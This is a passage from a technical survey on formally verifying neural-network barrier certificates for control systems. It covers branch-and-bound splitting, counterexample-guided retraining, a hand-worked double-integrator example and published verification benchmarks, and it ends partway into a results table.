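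Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, build their cover this way. They start with the whole state space, split it repeatedly, and discard each piece that provably contains no zero of φ. They also trim the pieces they keep. Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 in a region and the verifier knows that

x − 0.6 ≤ φ(x) ≤ x − 0.4.

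Then φ can be zero only between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, where the lower bound is at most zero and the upper bound is at least zero. The verifier can discard the other four-fifths of the region without splitting it. Interval bounds of −0.6 and 0.6 would not have allowed this, because they don't narrow down where in the region φ could be zero.

A check over the whole set does not need a boundary cover, because the verifier examines every region where φ might be zero or negative. Vertovec and colleagues first bound the network's output on each region. If the bounds show that the region lies entirely outside the barrier function's set, they skip the derivative condition there.

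### The splitting algorithm

When the bounds on a region are inconclusive, the verifier splits the region and tries again on the pieces. This is branch and bound. A version that combines the tests described so far keeps a list of regions to examine, starting with the boundary cover, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the first region on the list and bound φ over it. If the bounds exclude zero, discard the region.
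2. Choose a corner of the input box, for example the best control at the centre of the region.
3. Compute an upper bound on φ̇ + αφ under that control. If the bound is at most zero, mark the region as proved.
4. Otherwise, evaluate the condition at a few states in the region, using the best control at each one. If any state violates it, stop and report that state.
5. If none does, split the region and add the pieces to the end of the list.

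If the list runs out, the verifier has proved the claim. If the verifier reaches a limit on time or on the number of splits first, some regions remain undecided.

Hu and colleagues choose one control, compute the bound from Theorem 2, and halve the box if the bound fails. They allow up to 1,000 iterations per box. They record the pieces they have verified and try other corners of the input box as controls on the rest. The original box passes only if the verified pieces cover all of it, including parts that the boundary does not reach.

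Adding new pieces to the end of the list makes the search breadth-first, so the verifier examines all pieces of one size before any smaller ones. A depth-first search would keep splitting one piece and could use its whole budget on a single spot where the condition has no margin. Breadth-first search needs more memory because it stores every open piece, but these pieces are easy to process together. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor.

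A limit of 1,000 splits allows much less refinement in higher dimensions. If every piece failed, the number of pieces would double each round, and the splits would run out after about ten rounds. Ten halvings, shared equally among the dimensions, would shrink each side of a box to about a tenth of its length in three dimensions, but only to about a third in six. In practice many pieces pass early, which leaves more splits for the difficult ones.

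### Choosing where to cut

The simplest way to split a box is to halve it along one dimension, which the verifier must choose. When approximating dynamics, Mathiesen and colleagues prioritize the dimension that contributes most to the Taylor remainder. This is sensible when the remainder is the main source of error, but for a ReLU barrier function the unstable neurons often matter more.

Vertovec and colleagues argue that boxes suit the derivative condition poorly because it usually couples several state variables nonlinearly. They use simplices instead, and split each one at the midpoint of its longest edge. For example, the longest edge of the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the cut goes from its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), to the opposite vertex, (1, 0). Halving a box into smaller boxes cannot produce a diagonal cut like this one. In the lower-left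 piece, the longest edge is horizontal and the next cut is vertical.

A simplex also has fewer vertices than a box, 7 instead of 64 in six dimensions, so finding the largest value of a linear bound takes less work. However, the standard subdivision splits a box into 6 simplices in three dimensions and 720 in six.

The longest-edge rule also depends on the units. In the cart-pole benchmark, the pole angle spans about 1 radian and the cart's speed spans 6 m/s. Unless the program rescales the variables, it will split the speed range several times before it splits the angle range, even if the condition is more sensitive to the angle.

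Neither rule takes the network's creases into account. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, propose cutting where a chosen ReLU neuron switches on. Their example is a small network that computes the larger of two inputs,

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y between 0 and 1.

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier keeps halving the inputs until both lie between 1 − w and 1. The neuron's input, y − x, then lies between −w and w, and the upper line for the ReLU is ½(y − x + w). The bound on the output is

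x + ½(y − x + w) = ½(x + y + w),

which equals 1 + w/2 at x = y = 1. However small the box, the bound stays above 1, so the verifier never finishes. One diagonal cut along y = x solves the problem. On one side the neuron is on and the output is y, and on the other it is off and the output is x. Neither can exceed 1.

In deeper layers, the verifier has only linear bounds on a neuron's input, not an exact formula. Hjort and Rezine then split the region into up to three pieces: one where the lower bound is at least zero, so the neuron is on; one where the upper bound is at most zero, so it is off; and one between them where the neuron is undecided. The pieces are no longer boxes, so the verifier needs a linear-programming solver to find the range of the inputs in each one.

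The method was compared with ReluVal, an earlier tool that halves one input at a time, on networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It needed fewer pieces than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases. In one case, it verified the claim with 64 pieces, while ReluVal needed about 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because running its solver takes much longer than halving an input. The advantage of having fewer pieces could be even smaller on a graphics processor, because the halving method can process many pieces at once.

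Hjort and Rezine did not test barrier functions, where such cuts might help more because fixing a neuron's state tightens the bounds on the gradient as well as the output. If g is constant, the control coefficients of a ReLU network change only at creases, so a cut along a crease may also determine which control is best. However, Hjort and Rezine mark the neuron as fully on or off in the two outer pieces, which is correct for the output but could repeat the error in the diamond example when there is a control input.

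### How the work grows with dimension

With 20 intervals per state variable, the car's three-dimensional grid has 20³ = 8,000 boxes, the flying robot's six-dimensional grid has 64 million, and a ten-dimensional grid would have about 10 trillion.

Checking only the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the state space, divides these numbers by about 20. That leaves about 400 boxes in three dimensions, 3.2 million in six and 512 billion in ten. At 1,000 boxes per second, the verifier would need less than a second in three dimensions, just under an hour in six and about 16 years in ten. Hu and colleagues list the exponential growth in boundary boxes as a limitation and consider state spaces with more than ten dimensions difficult.

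A finer grid makes this worse, because halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number on the boundary by about 4 in three dimensions and by about 32 in six.

Starting with large regions and splitting only where necessary avoids much of this work. How much it avoids depends on the margin by which the condition holds. Suppose the bound on a region is too high by at most K times the region's width w, and the condition holds with a margin of m. The verifier can stop splitting once w is at most m/K. Where the margin is half as large, the regions must be half as wide, and covering that part of the boundary in a six-dimensional state space takes about 32 times as many.

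Vertovec and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their programs split the state space most finely where the derivative condition or the network's output was close to zero, and left large regions elsewhere. Five of their six benchmarks required between 1,432 and 25,446 regions. The sixth required more than 3 million, though its network was no larger than most of the others.

However, adaptive splitting does not remove the exponential growth. If the margin is small over most of the boundary, the verifier has to split almost everywhere and ends up with nearly a fine grid.

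### Proved, violated or undecided

A sound verifier can return one of three results for a region. The condition is proved if an upper bound on its left side is at most zero throughout the region. It is violated if there is a state where the left side is positive even with the best control. Otherwise the region is undecided. Li and colleagues' tool labels these results "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

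Vertovec and colleagues compute two linear functions for each simplex, one to prove the condition and the other to refute it. The second bounds the left side of the condition from below. If this bound is positive at a state where φ is at most zero, that state is a counterexample, so φ is not valid and the verifier can stop. If neither function proves or refutes the condition, the verifier splits the simplex. Ren and colleagues also give an algorithm that can both verify and falsify ReLU networks, for systems without a control input.

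A failed bound says little about whether there is a real violation. Compare the cart's valid network, whose second crease is at 5 m/s, with the faulty one, whose second crease is at 5.8 m/s. For speeds between 4 and 6 m/s, the slope in v can be 1 or 2 in both networks. The verifier therefore computes the same upper bound for both under full braking,

φ̇ ≤ v − 5,

which rises to 1 at 6 m/s. Both networks fail the test with exactly the same bound.

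Evaluating the condition at individual states distinguishes the valid network from the faulty one. On the boundary at 5.5 m/s, the lowest achievable φ̇ is −4.5 for the valid network and +0.5 for the faulty one, so the faulty network has a real violation. Hjort and Rezine suggest the midpoint of each piece as a simple and efficient state to test. Testing only the midpoint of the whole region, 5 m/s, would have missed the violation, because neither network violates the condition there, but after one split 5.5 m/s is the midpoint of the upper half.

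A candidate counterexample has to pass two checks. First, the condition must fail for every allowed control, not only for the one the verifier chose for the region. The program can check this with the formula for the best control at a single state. Second, if the claim concerns only the boundary, the state must lie on it, because even a valid function can fail the condition just outside the set. A ReLU network φ is linear on each piece, so the program can move a candidate near the boundary along its piece until φ is zero and evaluate the condition again.

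Random sampling is a simple way to find candidates. Another is to start at a random state and follow the gradient of φ̇ towards larger violations. This works better for smooth networks than for ReLU networks. On a flat piece of a ReLU network, ∇φ is constant, so φ̇ changes only because the velocity changes. The gradient of φ̇ therefore doesn't show whether violations are larger on the neighbouring piece, and the search may need many starting points to find a violation on a small piece.

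Hu and colleagues use sampled counterexamples to estimate an upper limit on the verified rate. Suppose a verifier proves the condition in 70 of 100 boundary boxes, and sampling finds violations in 10 of the others. A perfect verifier could then prove between 70% and 90% of the boxes, because the remaining 20 are undecided. They call the upper limit unsound because sampling can miss violations, in which case the true limit would be lower.

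More splitting can settle some undecided boxes, and a complete method can settle the rest if the network is small enough. But a region may stay undecided forever if the condition has no margin. In the cart's valid network, the second neuron's input is exactly zero at 5 m/s. A verifier that treats such a neuron as undecided gets a bound of w for speeds between 5 and 5 + w, and splitting can shrink this bound but never bring it to zero.

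### Retraining on counterexamples

If the verifier finds a real violation, or cannot reach a result for a region in reasonable time, the usual remedy is to change the network and verify it again. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes an early version of this loop for systems without a control input. The method uses three batches of training data, sampled from the starting states, the unsafe states and the whole state space. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it adds that state to the batch for the requirement that failed, and training continues.

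Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, extended the loop to systems with a bounded control input. They train the network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), then run a branch-and-bound verifier over the whole state space. The verifier starts with boxes that extend 0.2 from their centre in each dimension, and splits any that fail until they extend no more than 0.005. The centres of the boxes that still fail become new training samples. The loop ends when every box passes or after 100 rounds.

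These centres may not be true counterexamples, because the verifier has only failed to prove the condition around them. Training on them cannot lead to a false proof, since the final network still has to pass the verifier, but it can waste training. With the penalties from the first section, a state that already satisfies the condition adds nothing to the loss, so training on it does not change the network, and the same box may fail again in the next round.

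Training for a margin helps with this. In their loss function, Wang and colleagues require the condition to hold by at least 0.05. They note that this makes the condition easier to satisfy but the safe set smaller. If training moves the second crease in the cart's network from 5 to 4.5 m/s, one split at 5 m/s is enough to verify the speeds between 4 and 6 m/s, which the verifier could never finish before. The safe set also shrinks, so a cart at 10 m/s has to keep 15.5 m from the wall instead of 15 m.

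Wang and colleagues tested the loop on an inverted pendulum with two state variables, using a tanh network with 36 neurons in one hidden layer. After 200 epochs without the verifier, a dense set of test states still contained violations. They then switched on the verifier, and the network passed after 240 epochs. The process took about 20 minutes. As a separate check, they evaluated the network on a grid of a million states and found no violations.

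The method does not scale easily to systems with more state variables. To shrink a box from 0.2 to below 0.005, the verifier has to halve it six times in each dimension, which can produce 4,096 pieces for the pendulum and nearly 17 million for the paper's other system, a point robot with four state variables. The paper gives detailed verification results only for the pendulum. For the robot, it reports that no training run with the safety filter hit an obstacle, which is encouraging but not a proof.

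The paper allows the program to bound the dynamics with either Taylor models or sampling. Bounds from sampling are not guaranteed to contain the true velocity, so anyone who uses the method should check which of the two the program uses.

Retraining usually changes φ everywhere, so the verifier has to start again after each round. Improving φ at one state can also make it fail at another, and Wang and colleagues warn that training can get stuck this way. They use a second network to guide the choice of control during training, but they do not guarantee that the loop of training and verification will succeed.

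### Making the loop terminate

*Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) addresses the possibility that the loop never ends. According to the documentation for their code, *Neural Barrier Function*, they first train the whole network, then fine-tune only its last linear layer using convex optimisation, which has strong convergence guarantees. The documentation also reports a higher success rate.

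Changing only the last layer makes the problem much simpler. Write the network as φ(x) = wᵀz(x) + b, where z(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and w and b are the weights and bias of the final one. If the hidden layers stay fixed and the velocity at x is known, the derivative condition at x becomes

wᵀ(ż + αz) + αb ≤ 0,

where ż is the rate at which z changes. This is a linear inequality in w and b. Each counterexample adds one such inequality, which rules out the current weights and all others that fail at the same state. The optimiser then looks for weights that satisfy every inequality collected so far. If all the layers could change, the inequality would no longer be linear in the weights, and the optimiser could get stuck. Fixing the hidden layers also means that the verifier can reuse its bounds on their neurons.

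This argument requires the velocity at each state to be fixed, so the system must either have no control input or use a controller chosen in advance. If the controller can choose the best input, the problem may no longer be convex. For example, suppose φ̇ = wu + 0.5 with u between −1 and 1. The best input gives φ̇ = 0.5 − |w|, so the condition holds if w is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Both 1 and −1 are valid weights, but their average, 0, is not.

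The condition must also apply at every state in a fixed region, because if it applied only on the boundary, the set of states to check would move whenever the weights changed. Fine-tuning can only find functions that the trained hidden layers can represent. If none of those functions is valid, the first stage has to start again with different hidden layers.

### Training on the bounds themselves

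The methods above train on individual states and use the verifier to find better ones. Certified training instead uses a loss that depends on bounds over whole regions. Li and colleagues note that linear bound propagation is differentiable, so an optimiser can calculate how each weight affects a bound and adjust the weights to tighten it.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues apply this to barrier functions for systems without a control input. Their loss is the sum of three parts, with a small constant ε > 0:

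- [ε − φ_low]₊, where φ_low is a lower bound on φ over the unsafe states;
- [φ_high]₊, where φ_high is an upper bound on φ over the starting states;
- [D_high + ε]₊ for each region in the boundary cover, where D_high is an upper bound on φ̇ over that region.

These resemble the penalties for individual samples, but a loss of zero now shows that φ is positive at every unsafe state, at most zero at every starting state, and falling everywhere on the boundary. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state from a starting state, and no separate verification step is necessary. The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to compute a new cover in every training step.

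The loss can be positive even if φ is already valid, because the bounds may be loose. The optimiser then changes the network to make the bounds tighter. This favours functions that are easy to verify, though they may describe a smaller set than a network trained on samples would.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that their approach scales well with the number of state variables. Their results do not show how well it would work with a bounded control input. A natural extension would be to choose one control for each region of the cover, as Hu and colleagues do, and use it to compute D_high. Regions where the best control changes sign would then need splitting during training as well.

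The same code trains the network and proves the result, so if it computes a bound incorrectly, training could produce weights that bring the loss to zero only because of that error. Checking the finished network with an independent verifier would guard against this, and would take much less time than running that verifier after every round of training.

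## A small example verified by hand

The point mass that Hu and colleagues use as an illustration is simple enough to verify by hand. With position x₁, speed x₂ and acceleration u, it moves as

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, with u between −1 and 1.

Engineers call this system the double integrator. It is the cart again, except that x₁ grows as the mass moves right, towards whatever it has to avoid. The barrier function is the two-neuron network

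φ = ReLU(√2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(√2x₁ − x₂) − 0.05,

and α is 0.5.

The paper gives a box of states, the range of the gradient over that box and one split. It leaves the rest to software and does not report the resulting bounds. The α term it prints after the split also does not match φ. The bounds, the completed proof and the counterexample below are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

### The set and its flat pieces

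Let a₁ = √2x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = √2x₁ − x₂ be the inputs to the two neurons. As the mass moves, they change at the rates

ȧ₁ = √2x₂ + u and ȧ₂ = √2x₂ − u.

Since both neurons have an output weight of 1, φ̇ is the sum of these rates over the neurons that are on. The network has four flat pieces, and the boundary φ = 0 crosses three of them:

| Neurons on | Gradient of φ | φ̇ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
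| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | None (φ = −0.05) |
| First only | (√2, 1) | √2x₂ + u | x₂ = 0.05 − √2x₁ |
| Second only | (√2, −1) | √2x₂ − u | x₂ = √2x₁ − 0.05 |
| Both | (2√2, 0) | 2√2x₂ | x₁ = 0.0177 |

With position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, the set φ ≤ 0 is a wedge that opens to the left. It contains velocities from −0.19 to 0.19 at position −0.1, and from −0.05 to 0.05 at position 0. The wedge would come to a point at position 0.0354, but a vertical edge cuts it off at 0.0177 (exactly 0.05/(2√2)), where velocities range from −0.025 to 0.025.

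### The first attempt on the whole box

Hu and colleagues start with positions from −0.1 to 0 and speeds from −0.1 to 0.1. Over this box, both a₁ and a₂ run from −0.241 to 0.1, so both neurons are unstable.

Each neuron that is on adds √2 to the first gradient entry. The backward pass treats the neurons as independent, so it allows both to be on at once and gives the range [0, 2√2]. But both can be on only if √2x₁ > |x₂|, which requires the position x₁ to be positive. No state in the box has a positive position, so at most one neuron is on and the exact range is [0, √2], as the paper prints. The second entry lies in [−1, 1] either way.

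The velocity is (x₂, u), which is already linear, so there is no Taylor remainder to add. The verifier now fixes u and applies Theorem 2. The first gradient entry is never negative, and it contributes at most 2√2·ReLU(x₂). The second entry can have either sign, so it contributes 1 if u = 1, and also 1 if u = −1. Both choices of control therefore give the same bound:

φ̇ ≤ 1 + 2√2·ReLU(x₂).

This bound is at least 1 everywhere in the box and reaches 1.28 at a speed of 0.1. Using the exact gradient range would lower the peak only to 1.14. Adding 0.5φ changes the bound by at most 0.025, so the test fails by a wide margin.

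The condition still holds throughout the box. Where both neurons are off, φ̇ is zero and 0.5φ is −0.025. Where one is on, the best control brings φ̇ below −0.85. The bound is so high because no single control works at both positive and negative speeds.

### Splitting at speed zero

Cutting the region at speed zero, as Hu and colleagues do, allows u = −1 in the upper half and u = 1 in the lower half. In the upper half, speeds run from 0 to 0.1. The second neuron is off because a₂ is never positive, but a₁ runs from −0.141 to 0.1, so the first neuron is still unstable. The gradient entries lie in [0, √2] and [0, 1].

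With u = −1, the first entry contributes at most √2x₂. The second entry multiplies a velocity of −1, so its largest contribution is 0, when the entry is 0. The bound is

φ̇ ≤ √2x₂,

which reaches 0.14. This is much lower than before but still positive. On the part of the boundary in this half, the first neuron is on and the true value is √2x₂ − 1, between −0.93 and −0.86.

The gap of 1 arises because the bound treats one neuron as both on and off, which is impossible in any single state. It takes the neuron as on for the first gradient entry, where being on raises φ, and as off for the second, where being on would let the brakes lower φ. The linear backward pass of Shi and colleagues would not fix this, because it bounds each gradient entry separately and so loses the dependence between the two.

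A verifier could avoid the loss in this network by multiplying by the velocity first. This gives φ̇ = D₁(√2x₂ − 1), where D₁ is the neuron's derivative. The factor in parentheses is negative throughout the upper half and D₁ is at least 0, so φ̇ ≤ 0.

The lower half is the mirror image except for the sign of the speed. The second neuron is unstable, and with u = 1 both contributions are at most zero, so the bound on φ̇ is 0. The misprint matters here. The correct α term in this half is

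0.5(ReLU(√2x₁ − x₂) − 0.05),

but the paper prints a minus sign in front of the ReLU. With the printed sign, the total is never above −0.025 and the lower half passes at once. With the correct sign, the total reaches 0.025 at position 0 and speed −0.1, so it fails narrowly and the verifier has to split again. The failure is another false alarm, because the true value at that state is about −1.12.

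The condition for the upper half has the same misprint. There it removes the ReLU that is on and keeps the one that is off, which makes the α term −0.025 everywhere. The upper half fails under both versions of the condition, with a maximum of 0.12 as printed and 0.17 when corrected.

### Making the regions small enough

The upper half needs regions in which the first neuron is always on. Take positions from −0.02 to 0 and speeds from 0.054 to 0.074. The boundary runs diagonally through this square, from the bottom edge to the top. The smallest value of a₁ is at the lower left corner:

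√2 × (−0.02) + 0.054 = 0.026.

This is positive, so the first neuron is on throughout, while a₂ is at most −0.054 and the second neuron is off. The gradient is exactly (√2, 1). With u = −1,

φ̇ = √2x₂ − 1 ≤ √2 × 0.074 − 1 ≈ −0.90.

The α term adds at most 0.012, so the total is at most −0.88, which proves the condition for the whole square. The bound is tight because the gradient is constant and the dynamics are linear.

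A short calculation shows how small a square has to be for this to work wherever it sits on this part of the boundary. Suppose a square with sides of length s contains a boundary state. At that state, a₁ = 0.05. Moving left by up to s lowers a₁ by up to √2s, and moving down by up to s lowers it by up to s, so nowhere in the square is a₁ below

0.05 − (1 + √2)s.

This is positive if s is less than 0.05/(1 + √2), or about 0.0207. The worst case is a square that touches the boundary only at its upper right corner. In a square of side 0.0207 or more, the first neuron can be stable or unstable, depending on the square's position.

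The limit is proportional to the 0.05 in φ, which is the difference in a₁ between the crease and the boundary. If training had produced 0.005 instead, the squares would have to be ten times smaller, even though the network's slopes and the brakes' strength would be the same.

Repeated halving produces squares with sides of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. At 0.025, which is slightly above the limit, three squares cover the boundary in the upper half, and the first neuron happens to be on throughout all of them:

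| Positions | Speeds | Lowest a₁ | Bound on φ̇ | Bound on φ̇ + 0.5φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.025 to 0 | 0.050 to 0.075 | 0.015 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| −0.025 to 0 | 0.075 to 0.100 | 0.040 | −0.86 | −0.83 |
| −0.050 to −0.025 | 0.075 to 0.100 | 0.004 | −0.86 | −0.85 |

In the lower half, the three mirror-image squares pass with u = 1, which gives φ̇ ≤ −1.07. Together, the checks on the six squares prove the derivative condition on every part of the boundary inside the paper's box.

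### Why the whole box would never pass

Those six squares cover the boundary but only a small part of the box, and Hu and colleagues' procedure requires the verified pieces to cover the whole box. With Theorem 2 as printed and cuts parallel to the axes, the upper half would never pass, no matter how many times it was split.

The problem occurs on the crease where a₁ = 0. At position −0.05 and speed 0.0707, for example, the first neuron is unstable in any piece around the state, however small. With u = −1, the bound on φ̇ is √2 × 0.0707 = 0.1. Since φ = −0.05 on the crease, the α term subtracts only 0.025, which leaves a positive total of 0.075. The total is also positive along the crease at every other speed above about 0.018. Using u = 1 would make it larger.

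None of these states is on the boundary. If the verifier discards pieces that provably contain no zero of φ, it soon removes all the pieces along the crease and finishes. Multiplying by the velocity first would also work, since it gives φ̇ ≤ 0 in the upper half and a total of −0.025 on the crease. The lower half does not have this problem, because the bound on φ̇ there is 0 and the α term makes the total negative on the crease.

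At position 0 and speed 0, both neurons have an input of exactly zero, and the cut at speed zero passes through this state. The printed conditions treat one neuron as off in each half. The same shortcut led to a false proof for the diamond-shaped set, but it doesn't affect the boundary here because φ = −0.05 at this state, and the boundary is where φ = 0.

### A counterexample to the right of the box

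The paper's box stops at position 0, but the set extends further. There is more boundary to check between positions 0 and 0.0177, including the vertical edge that cuts off the wedge.

Take the state x = (0.0177, 0.02), where the first number stands for 0.05/(2√2). The neuron inputs are

a₁ = 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.045 and a₂ = 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.005.

Both are positive, so both neurons are on and φ = 0.045 + 0.005 − 0.05 = 0. The state is on the boundary. Adding the two rates from earlier gives

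φ̇ = (√2x₂ + u) + (√2x₂ − u) = 2√2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.057.

The input cancels, so φ rises at this rate whatever the controller does. A safety filter would have to satisfy 0·u ≤ −0.057, which is impossible. So φ is not a valid barrier function for this system, even though the derivative condition holds everywhere on the boundary inside the paper's box.

Hu and colleagues' rule for the best control also fails at this state. It sets u = −1 when a₁ is positive and u = 1 when a₂ is positive. The two cases never occur together inside their box, but both occur here, and the rule gives opposite controls because the control coefficient is zero.

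The physical reason is the same as for φ = −d in the first section. On the piece where both neurons are on, φ = 2√2x₁ − 0.05, which depends only on position, so the vertical edge sets the same position limit at every speed. A mass that reaches this edge while moving right at 0.02 travels another 0.0002 before it stops, even under full braking, and φ rises to about 0.0006.

This overshoot is very small and would probably disappear in the sensor noise on a real robot. It still disproves the claim of forward invariance, so a verifier should not accept the claim.

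Every state on the vertical edge with a positive speed fails in the same way. The rate at which φ rises grows with speed, up to 0.071 at the corner where the edge meets the upper side of the wedge. The corner fails too. If the mass brakes, it moves into the piece where φ depends only on position, and φ rises. If it accelerates enough to stay out of that piece, φ rises at least as fast.

Stronger brakes would not help. Under Zhang and colleagues' test for unlimited inputs, the interior of a flat piece can fail only where the control coefficient is zero. In this network, the coefficient is 1 when only the first neuron is on and −1 when only the second is on, so those two pieces would pass. Only the piece with both neurons on needs checking. Because the dynamics are linear, a linear program can check it, and would find that the worst value is the rate of 0.071 at the corner.

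Ren and colleagues' theorem on flat pieces also applies to a fixed controller. At the counterexample, u has no effect on φ̇, so this one state rules out every Lipschitz continuous controller.

The boundary also fails far to the left, where the cause is instead too little braking force, as with the cart with φ = v − kd. On the upper side of the wedge, full braking gives φ̇ = √2x₂ − 1, which is positive at speeds above 0.707. The boundary reaches that speed at position −0.46. A stronger brake or a lower speed limit would remove this failure.

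### How a verifier would find it

Suppose the verifier also examines positions from 0 to 0.1, again with speeds from −0.1 to 0.1. At the midpoint of this box, where the position is 0.05 and the speed is 0, φ̇ = 0 and φ = 0.091. The condition seems to fail there because φ̇ + 0.5φ is 0.046, but the midpoint is outside the set. On this flat piece φ depends only on position, so moving the state left to 0.0177 puts it on the boundary. The speed is still 0 there and φ does not rise, so the first candidate is a false alarm.

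Five halvings later, one of the pieces is the square where position and speed both range from 0 to 0.025. Its midpoint, (0.0125, 0.0125), is inside the set, with φ = −0.015 and both neurons on. Increasing the position until the point reaches the boundary gives (0.0177, 0.0125). At this boundary point, φ̇ = 0.035 for every control, so it is a real counterexample and the verifier can stop.

### Adding a constant does not repair it

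Adding a positive constant C to φ, the repair for containment described earlier, only moves the problem here. The vertical edge shifts left to

x₁ = (0.05 − C)/(2√2),

where it covers speeds up to (0.05 − C)/2. With C = 0.01, for example, the edge is at position 0.0141. A mass that reaches it at a speed of 0.01 still raises φ at a rate of 0.028, whatever the control.

The edge shrinks as C grows and disappears only when C reaches 0.05. At that value, the new function and its gradient are both zero everywhere in the remaining set, so the derivative condition holds regardless of how the system moves. With a larger C, the set is empty.

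A constant can still provide a practical buffer. Within the paper's range of speeds, if a mass starts with φ ≤ −0.001 and brakes fully, it stops before φ reaches zero, because the overshoot raises φ by less than 0.0009. This guarantee is weaker than forward invariance. The mass stays in the larger set if it starts in the smaller one and the controller brakes in time, but the usual filter would still have no solution in some states.

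To repair φ itself, someone has to change its shape, for example by removing the vertical edge and letting the two sides of the wedge meet:

φ = √2x₁ + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − 0.05.

The last two ReLUs add up to the absolute speed, so the position limit now tightens as the speed rises. The control u = −√2x₂ prevents φ from rising anywhere on the boundary, and it stays within the input limits at speeds up to 0.707. The tip of the wedge is at position 0.0354. If that is too far to the right, adding a constant C to φ can now move it left, because the same control prevents φ from rising wherever the boundary is. With C = 0.025, the tip is at 0.0177, the old position limit.

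The repaired function is valid at those speeds but awkward to verify. At the tip the speed is zero, and only u = 0 keeps φ from rising on both sides. A verifier that checks only the corners of the input box could not verify any region with the tip in its interior, since u = 1 and u = −1 each give φ̇ ≈ 1 on one side. If it splits the region at speed zero and treats each neuron as fully on or off, both halves pass. That result is correct here, but the same method wrongly accepts the diamond. A sound verifier would have to keep both gradients at the tip and also check u = 0, and even then the condition holds there with no margin.

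## What the published tests found

The network in the hand example had two hidden neurons. Three published studies test derivative bounds on networks with 6 to 512 hidden neurons, for systems with two to six state variables. In each study, the method's developers also ran the tests.

Two of the studies, one by Hu and colleagues and the other the LightCROWN paper, report a verified rate. They cover the boundary with grid boxes and calculate the fraction of boxes in which the verifier proved the derivative condition. Each box counts equally, however little of the boundary it contains. The total number of boxes depends on the network as well as the grid, because each network has its own boundary.

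### Three robots and one obstacle

Hu and colleagues' robots move in a square 4 m wide that contains one rectangular obstacle, 1 m by 2 m. There are three models:

- a Dubins car with three state variables (position and heading), whose inputs are its speed and turning rate;
- a point robot with four state variables (position and velocity), whose inputs are its accelerations;
- a planar quadrotor, which flies in a vertical plane, with six state variables (position, tilt and their rates of change), whose inputs are the thrusts of its two motors.

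The default networks have three hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. Hu and colleagues trained each network in two ways. Regular training penalises violations at the sampled states. Adversarial training first searches a small box around each sample for the state with the worst violation, then trains on that state. The box is the size of one cell on the default grid, which divides each variable's range into 20 cells.

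Hu and colleagues compared their method with two baselines that also use CROWN to bound the network, but reduce the bounds to plain numbers before multiplying the gradient by the velocity. The first, BBV, is the branch-and-bound verifier that Wang and colleagues built for their training loop. It had the same limit of 1,000 splits per box as Hu and colleagues' method. The second, NNCB-IBP, which Hu and colleagues adapted from a method for systems with random disturbances, does not split boxes.

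The table gives the verified rates in per cent, with three values per cell for α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Robot | Training | Hu and colleagues | BBV | NNCB-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | Regular | 70.0 / 72.9 / 70.6 | 61.7 / 49.2 / 44.8 | 44.6 / 43.7 / 42.5 |
| Dubins car | Adversarial | 77.8 / 73.0 / 73.2 | 75.0 / 71.9 / 69.5 | 62.3 / 60.1 / 57.7 |
| Point robot | Regular | 40.4 / 40.1 / 39.1 | 38.4 / 35.5 / 31.7 | 28.0 / 26.1 / 23.7 |
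| Point robot | Adversarial | 40.4 / 39.7 / 38.5 | 39.1 / 36.7 / 33.7 | 31.7 / 30.4 / 28.2 |
| Planar quadrotor | Regular | 35.4 / 38.2 / 34.1 | 31.4 / 31.9 / 29.0 | 30.1 / 27.9 / 24.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | Adversarial | 35.9 / 40.4 / 47.5 | 35.2 / 33.5 / 31.3 | 21.6 / 20.5 / 16.8 |

Hu and colleagues' method had the highest rate in all 18 settings. They report a 20% improvement, but the method's lead over BBV averages 7 percentage points across the table and exceeds 20 points only for the regularly trained car at α = 0.5 and 1.0. Some results under adversarial training are nearly ties, such as 73.0% against 71.9% for the car at α = 0.5. The table gives one rate per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence.

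NNCB-IBP's rate falls in every row as α grows, which is consistent with the earlier argument about interval bounds. A symbolic bound can instead let αφ offset φ̇ inside the set, which may be why Hu and colleagues' rate for the adversarially trained quadrotor rises with α from 35.9% to 47.5%. Splitting gives BBV some of the same benefit, because some pieces lie entirely inside the set, but its rate rises with α only once, from 31.4% to 31.9%.

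### A car that can stop instantly

The car gave the largest gaps, but it is an unusual test case because the controller can stop it completely. Its speed and turning rate can each be anything from −1 to 1, so both can be set to zero. The state then does not change, so φ̇ is zero and every network satisfies the derivative condition on its exact boundary. With α = 0, a verifier that tried this one control could pass every box without using the network's weights.

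Hu and colleagues' program checks only the corners of the input box, so it never tests stopping. The same difficulty arises in the earlier example with φ̇ = xu. The task is harder when α is above zero, because the boxes then include states just outside the set, where stopping is not enough because the controller has to make φ fall.

The car's verified rates are thus a reasonable measure of how tight the bounds are, but not evidence that training produced a good barrier function. The point robot and the quadrotor can't stop instantly, so their networks can actually violate the condition. Hu and colleagues verified between 34% and 48% of the boxes for these two robots. The table does not show how many of the other boxes contain real violations.

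### Finer grids and more splitting

Hu and colleagues also varied the grid for the car, with and without splitting. These are their own method's verified rates at α = 0.5:

| Cells per axis | Regular, no splitting | Regular, with splitting | Adversarial, no splitting | Adversarial, with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
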